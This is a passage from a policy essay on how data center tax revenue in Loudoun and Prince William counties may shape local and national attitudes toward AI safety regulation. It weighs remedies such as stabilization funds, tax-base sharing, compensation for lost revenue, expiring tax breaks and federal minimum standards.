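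Prince William's restrictions grew along with its dependence, the opposite of what the second premise predicts. But new data centers bring a county both more revenue and more neighbors who object to them. The votes show only that the complaints influenced the board more than the revenue did, so the revenue may still have made the board somewhat less restrictive than it would otherwise have been.

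### Who gains and who loses inside a county

Everyone who pays property tax in a host county gains a little from data centers, while the people who live beside them bear most of the noise. Prince William's latest cut in its real estate tax rate saves the average household $56 a year, and the cut is no larger for households next to gas turbines.

Higher electric bills could cancel the tax saving even for residents who never hear a data center. A hypothetical increase of $5 a month would cost a household $60 a year, more than the $56 saved through one year's tax cut, though that cut is not all the industry has paid for. UCLA's *Introducing POWERLESS*, a case study of Loudoun, lists rising energy and water rates among the main harms to residents, along with the concealment of information and damage to health and the environment.

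School officials benefit from data center tax revenue without having to approve any data centers. Deshundra Jefferson, who chairs Prince William County's board of supervisors, called this year's addition to the school budget "the largest dollar increase ever". The revenue also helps the budget office, which can balance the budget without asking homeowners for more tax.

Landowners can gain the most per person. Prince William's vacant data center land was worth about $1.3 million an acre in 2025, so someone with 50 acres owned land worth about $65 million, and that value depended largely on what the county would allow. Construction workers also have an interest in the next project being approved. Hinojosa's plan for Texas would require licensed union labor on data center projects, which might persuade some unions to accept stricter rules.

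Neighbors often win zoning disputes despite local dependence on data center taxes. Stigler's point that a small group with a lot at stake tends to defeat a large group with little at stake helps explain why. The neighbors and the industry both have this advantage, but the neighbors can also vote.

Some residents say they would pay to stop construction. A halt would leave the existing tax base in place, so the retired teacher who offered up to $1,500 a year in extra property tax would only have to help replace the lost growth in revenue. Suppose Loudoun's data center revenue, about $1.3 billion, would otherwise grow by 10 percent a year. If growth stopped at once and the county's roughly 150,000 households split the shortfall evenly, each would owe about $870 in the first year, which her offer would cover, but about $1,820 in the second, which is more than she offered.

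Projects already under way would delay the tax increase from a pause. This makes a pause easy to support now, and it means nobody yet knows how many residents would still support one after their taxes went up.

### Do opponents of data centers support AI safety rules?

Most of the opposition is about the data centers themselves. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities as voters' worries. Montgomery County, Maryland, adopted its moratorium after months of debate over electricity demand, the environment and utility rates, according to S&P Global. A disclosure law for AI developers wouldn't address any of these concerns.

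Polling does not clearly show how opposition to data centers is connected to concern about AI itself. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress, according to Mesa. The question combined the two, so a voter angry about an electric bill could give the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI.

When pollsters ask about each issue separately, large majorities support AI safety rules and oppose local data centers. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. If 70 percent of the same people opposed a local data center, at least half of them would hold both views. If the two opinions were unrelated, 56 percent would hold both. So even a large overlap wouldn't show that opposition to data centers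 leads people to support AI safety rules.

Politicians could connect the two issues even if voters don't. A governor who has seen voters punish politicians for supporting data centers might be more willing to sign an AI law that the same companies oppose. But in New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, seven months before she paused construction. The pause and the campaign for it therefore can't explain her signature, though she may already have been responding to the same public mood.

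In Texas, neither candidate's main proposals on data centers dealt with the safety of AI models. Hinojosa's were rules for facilities or for the deals behind them. Hinojosa wanted union labor, a ban on nondisclosure agreements, an end to subsidies, protection for households from higher power and water costs, and a say for communities in where data centers go.

The anger may affect AI safety most through Congress. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown will be able to vote on federal limits on AI, which no county supervisor can do. His campaign gives him little reason to protect the industry, but it doesn't commit him to any particular safety rule.

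### Quiet neighbors and full servers

A county could satisfy its residents and still oppose limits on AI. It could require data centers to be farther from homes, use quieter cooling and stop running gas turbines, without losing many servers. Its supervisors could then ask their members of Congress to vote against a cap on computing power. Both positions would be popular with homeowners who want quiet streets and low taxes.

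A building pause might even give the county more reason to oppose such a cap. If the county accepts no new data centers, its equipment tax revenue will eventually depend entirely on companies installing new machines in existing buildings. A rule that reduced those purchases would then do more damage, because no new buildings would make up for the lost revenue. The county could avoid this by using the pause to attract other businesses, as Briskman wants, but that would take much longer than a year.

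The zoning votes in Loudoun and Prince William show that intense local opposition to data centers can outweigh revenue, but AI safety rules probably wouldn't have such strong local support. Hundreds of people may come to a meeting about a noisy building beside their homes. The danger from an unsafe AI model is spread across the whole country, so no group of neighbors has a special reason to attend a hearing about it.

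Voters' anger may still discourage officials from helping the industry in public. Loudoun's pause ends in September 2027, and the county will need several more months to process the backlog of applications. All nine seats on its board are up for election that November. A supervisor who publicly lobbied Congress for AI companies that autumn would give an opponent an easy subject for an advertisement, though a private call to a member of Congress would be much less risky.

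## Ways to keep tax revenue from deciding regulation

If Loudoun County could still pay its teachers and deputies after a year without new servers, its supervisors would have little reason to lobby Congress against a limit on computing power. The county has begun to save for a bad year, but it has saved much less than it would lose if data centers stopped buying servers.

### Loudoun's stabilization fund

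Loudoun County had "no measures to manage data center industry revenue volatility and risk" in April 2023, according to *A Review of the Loudoun County Approved FY2024 Budget* (2023) by the Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition, a citizens' group. The group noted that projections of data center revenue for 2024 to 2026 had fallen by nearly $500 million in two years. The county board created its Revenue Stabilization Fund later in 2023, with a target of 10 percent of a year's data center taxes.

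Before the board adopted the fund, Data Center Dynamics reported that the county could use the money when taxes fell below projections and would then have three years to replace it. Those rules suit a forecast error better than a permanent drop in revenue. After a permanent drop, the county would lower its next projection to match, so taxes would no longer fall below it and the county could no longer draw on the fund. The county would also have to replace the money it had used from a smaller budget.

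Loudoun expects $1.3 billion from data centers in 2027, according to Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback, Report Details Industry’s Public Service*. A fund at its target would therefore hold $130 million, which the table compares with several losses. The loss from a halt in purchases is calculated on the assumption that purchases had been steady and that equipment supplies three-quarters of the revenue, slightly less than its share in fiscal 2024.

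| Loss | Amount | Share the fund would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall around the pandemic | $60 million | All |
| Revenue 10% below forecast | $130 million | All |
| One-year halt in server purchases, first year | $325 million | 40% |
| The same halt, over five years | $975 million | 13% |

Loudoun has other savings. The rating agency S&P put its available reserves at more than 30 percent of expenditures, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Bond agencies reaffirm Loudoun’s triple-A ratings*. The county could probably get through a one-year halt in purchases by spending some of these reserves, but that would make sense only if supervisors trusted that purchases would resume.

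Neighboring counties also design their reserves for short emergencies. Arlington County's *Financial & Debt Management Policies* limits the use of stabilization money to "unexpected, temporary events". Stafford County's *Principles of High Performance Financial Management* caps withdrawals at half of the reserve in one year and requires the county to restore the money within five years.

The county can't use the money it saves for schools or tax cuts. The main objection to a reserve is that it may make supervisors more comfortable relying on the industry. Data centers' share of Loudoun's local taxes rose from 33 percent in fiscal 2024 to 45 percent in fiscal 2027, after the board had created the fund. The AI boom would have raised the share anyway, but the fund didn't stop the increase.

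The fund hasn't ended the county's lobbying either. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Centers in Loudoun* notes that the county's legislative program supported extending the state's sales tax exemption, and the county's economic development director was still defending it in 2026.

### Paying cash for construction

Loudoun often collects more than it budgets, and its policy is to spend the surplus only on one-time needs. Clifton reported in *It’s not free money* that the fiscal 2024 surplus was nearly $260 million, including nearly $100 million from data center taxes. The board put about $173 million of the surplus into construction. The next year's surplus was $194 million, Clifton reported in *BOS assigns $194M FY25 budget surplus to one-time priorities*.

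Some residents wanted the county to send the money back. Supervisor Matthew Letourneau replied that any rebate would have to be proportional to what each taxpayer had paid, so most of it would go to data centers.

Paying cash reduces dependence because it leaves no debt. If the county borrowed $100 million at 4 percent for 20 years, it would owe about $7.4 million every year, whether or not data centers were still buying servers. If it paid cash, it would save about $47 million in interest. In the county's six-year construction plan, local taxes now cover 29 percent of the cost, up from 24 percent two years earlier, and borrowing covers 56 percent, down from 61 percent.

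Spending a surplus on a new building, such as a library, can still commit the county to decades of salaries, because the building needs staff. Blue Ridge Leader reported that many of the 188 positions in Loudoun's fiscal 2027 budget are for new facilities. Repaying old debt early would avoid this problem, and Prince William County's *Principles of Sound Financial Management* (2024) lists that among the permitted uses of the county's excess balance.

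Henrico County, near Richmond, puts data center tax revenue into a housing fund that helps first-time buyers with down payments. If the revenue fell, the county could make fewer grants without laying anyone off, although families waiting for homes would be disappointed.

In 2021, Loudoun's staff proposed getting 60 percent of local tax revenue from real estate and relying less on taxes on equipment. This would make revenue steadier, since buildings don't lose value the way servers do. But it might not make the county less dependent on data centers, which now make up 71 percent of the value of its business real estate. To reduce that dependence, Loudoun would have to collect more from homeowners or spend less.

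The Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition's *County Fiscal Vision* reports that the county began moving in this direction in 2026 by slowing spending growth and committing not to cut data center taxes. The new budget still added staff and lowered the vehicle tax, so supervisors haven't yet had to make the harder choices.

### A fund that outlasts the industry

Alaska has gone much further than Loudoun in saving revenue from one industry. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund invests around the world, so it can keep paying after Alaska's oil runs out. In most recent years, the fund has provided more of the state's general spending money than oil has.

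Suppose Loudoun put a quarter of its data center revenue, or $325 million a year, into a fund. If the fund earned 4 percent a year after inflation, it would hold about $3.9 billion after ten years. The county could then spend about $156 million a year without shrinking the fund, enough to replace 12 percent of today's data center revenue. To replace all of it, the county would need a fund of $32.5 billion, equal to 25 years of that revenue.

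If Loudoun County made up for the $325 million by raising its real estate tax rate, the owner of an average home would pay nearly $1,500 more a year. The rate would have to rise by about 19 cents, since each cent raised about $17.3 million in fiscal 2026. Virginia also restricts how counties invest public money, so Loudoun would probably need the legislature's permission to run a fund like Alaska's.

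Alaska's experience also suggests that savings don't end political support for an industry. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and its politicians still generally favor drilling. But oil provides well-paid jobs in Alaska, which a fund can't replace. Data centers provide few jobs, so a large fund might do more to make Loudoun's supervisors independent of the industry than Alaska's fund has done for its legislators.

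A fund has to invest outside the industry to reduce a community's dependence on data centers. In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) propose a "community equity endowment", in which developers and investors put part of their shares in a data center into a fund for residents. Residents would share any windfall. This could be a fairer deal for the community, but it would also give residents a personal reason to oppose any rule that lowered the project's value.

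### Sharing the tax base

A 1971 Minnesota law reduces how much each city gains from attracting a business. Communities in the seven counties around Minneapolis and St. Paul contribute 40 percent of the growth in their commercial and industrial tax base to a common pool, and a formula returns more to places with less property value per person. A city that attracts an office tower keeps most of the new tax base, but its neighbors also benefit.

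A similar rule would weaken a county's reason to loosen AI safety rules, but not enough to remove it. In the earlier example, getting a rule loosened would bring a county $20.75 million in the first year and cause $200 million of expected harm nationally. If the county had to share 40 percent, it would keep $12.45 million, before counting anything it got back from the pool. It would then refuse the deal if it bore more than about 6 percent of the harm, instead of 10 percent. Loudoun has only 0.13 percent of the American population, so it would still gain more than it lost.

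Communities that contribute more than they receive tend to resent sharing tax revenue, and people living next to data centers could reasonably ask why communities that don't hear the noise should get the money.

Pooling the revenue across a whole state raises a more serious problem for AI policy, because every legislator would represent people who received some of the money. Loudoun and Prince William counties together expect about $1.85 billion a year from data centers, and Loudoun's revenue alone comes to about $3,000 per resident. If Virginia divided both counties' revenue equally among its residents, each would get about $210. No community would then depend on the industry as heavily as Loudoun does now, but the whole state would have some stake in it.

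Pooling data center tax revenue statewide could make the problem worse, because Virginia's legislature, unlike Loudoun County's board, can write AI laws. The pool would equal nearly 5 percent of the general spending in the state senate's budget plan. Tobacco settlement payments were only 1 or 2 percent of states' general fund spending, yet most states protected the companies from large appeal bonds. A regional pool like Minnesota's would involve fewer legislators. A state could also save pooled revenue instead of promising it to schools or using it for tax cuts.

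### Paying the places that lose

A government can also adopt a safety rule and compensate the places that lose revenue. When the utility PG&E agreed in 2016 to close California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant by 2025, it was paying about $22 million a year in property tax on the plant. After local governments objected, PG&E offered $85 million, with $75 million for schools and other public services and $10 million for economic development.

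In January 2018, state regulators refused to let PG&E charge its customers for the payment without the legislature's approval. The legislature approved the charge later that year. In 2022, after customers had started paying for the expected loss, the legislature decided to let the plant run until as late as 2030. Any compensation plan for AI rules would need a way to adjust if Congress changed its mind.

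Prince William County, for example, collected $218.1 million in taxes on data centers' computers in 2025. If purchases had been steady and then stopped for a year, and the equipment lost taxable value as in the earlier purchasing-freeze example, the county would lose about $73 million in the first year and $218 million over five years. Fully compensating the county for the five-year loss would cost about 64 cents per American. Adding Loudoun's $975 million would bring the total to around $3.50 per person.

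A permanent halt would cost more. The $75 million for public services around Diablo Canyon equaled about 3.4 years of the plant's property tax. At the same ratio, Prince William County would receive about $740 million.

These sums are small if the rule prevents a disaster, but they are hard to justify as fair. Moody's, another rating agency, puts Loudoun's income levels at more than double the national median. People in poorer places would pay to protect low tax rates in one of the country's richest counties. Congress could limit the payments to what a county needs to keep basic services running while it adjusts.

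If Congress compensated counties for tax revenue lost because of an AI safety rule, officials would disagree about which losses the rule had caused. Operators might buy fewer servers because of a recession or a lack of electricity, and a county would still have an incentive to blame the rule. A formula based on past tax records would be harder to manipulate than a claim for each lost purchase. But counties that expected Congress to cover any loss might come to depend more on data centers, so Congress should probably base the payments on revenue from before it proposed the rule.

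### Tax breaks with an end date

Virginia's promise to keep its sales tax exemption until 2035 made the exemption harder to repeal in 2026. If the state had granted it for five years at a time, legislators could have let it expire without breaking a promise, and companies would still have had enough time to plan for one generation of servers. The AI Now Institute recommends that local property tax breaks last no more than three years and cover no more than half of the tax.

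The Loudoun Chamber objects that if the state changes the terms for one industry, every other investor will see that it may change theirs too. This is a good argument against sudden repeal, but a much weaker one against an end date that companies know before they build. A drawback of short tax breaks is that they give companies a regular occasion to bargain. If an exemption came up for renewal in the same session as an AI bill, the industry could press for concessions on both.

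American states can't easily sign away their power to protect the public. Mississippi sold a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years and banned lotteries soon afterward. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because a legislature can't bargain away its power over public health and morals.

A government can make new rules expensive for itself by promising to compensate a company if the law changes, as some mining and oil contracts do. A data center agreement could instead state that the company will follow later safety laws and that the government owes it nothing if those laws raise its costs. The company might ask for a larger tax break in return, but the county would at least know how much revenue it was giving up to stay free to regulate.

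Banning nondisclosure agreements would help officials judge whether a company is likely to leave. Goetzel and colleagues argue that secretive site selection sets places against each other and rushes officials into deals for fear of missing out. If two counties could compare a developer's offers, they might find that neither needed to give up much. If only one state banned these agreements, it could lose some projects to states that still allowed them.

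### Truces between states

States could also agree to stop outbidding one another. Kansas and Missouri agreed in 2019 to stop using certain tax incentives to attract existing jobs across the state line in the Kansas City area, after years of paying companies to move short distances. The agreement did not cover everything, and Kansas later offered to pay up to 70 percent of the cost of a new football stadium. In December 2025, the Kansas City Chiefs announced that they would leave Missouri for the new stadium.

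A truce on data center tax breaks would need many states to join, since a company that can build in Virginia can often build in Ohio or Texas. The European Union has a stronger arrangement, because the European Commission can order a country to recover a subsidy that distorts competition. It used this power to make Ireland collect €13 billion from Apple. Congress could limit state tax breaks in a similar way, but poorer states would object that tax breaks are one of the few ways they can compete with places that have better power lines and more skilled workers.

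Ending tax breaks would also leave states with more data center revenue to protect, so a truce on tax breaks should include a plan to save some of that revenue.

### Letting Congress decide

Congress has a better reason than any county to weigh the full harm from an unsafe AI model, because its members together represent everyone in the country who might be hurt. The country as a whole would also gain no tax revenue if servers moved from Ohio to Virginia, because Ohio would lose what Virginia gained.

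But national regulators can depend on an industry too. In 2002, Georgia passed a strict law against predatory home loans. In 2003, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that oversees national banks, announced that the law didn't apply to those banks. In 2004, it exempted them from similar laws in every state. The agency gets nearly all of its budget from fees paid by the banks it oversees, and a bank can choose a state regulator instead. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters in 2004.

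The housing crash followed a few years later. Many of the worst loans came from lenders that weren't national banks, so the agency's decision was not the main cause, but it did prevent states from applying stronger laws to some of the country's largest lenders. A federal AI regulator would be less exposed to this pressure if Congress funded it from general taxes and developers couldn't choose a different regulator.

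Preemption would do the most damage if Congress replaced state AI laws with a weak national rule. Congress can avoid this by setting a minimum standard and letting states go further. The Clean Air Act works roughly this way for cars. California can ask for permission to set stricter limits, which other states can then copy. These permissions can be lost, though. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions from Congress canceling three of them.

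The three main AI bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place. A binding national minimum would prevent a state from using weaker rules to attract AI companies, as South Dakota did with credit card lenders, while letting California require more. Developers would still have to follow several sets of rules, which is their main argument for a single national standard.
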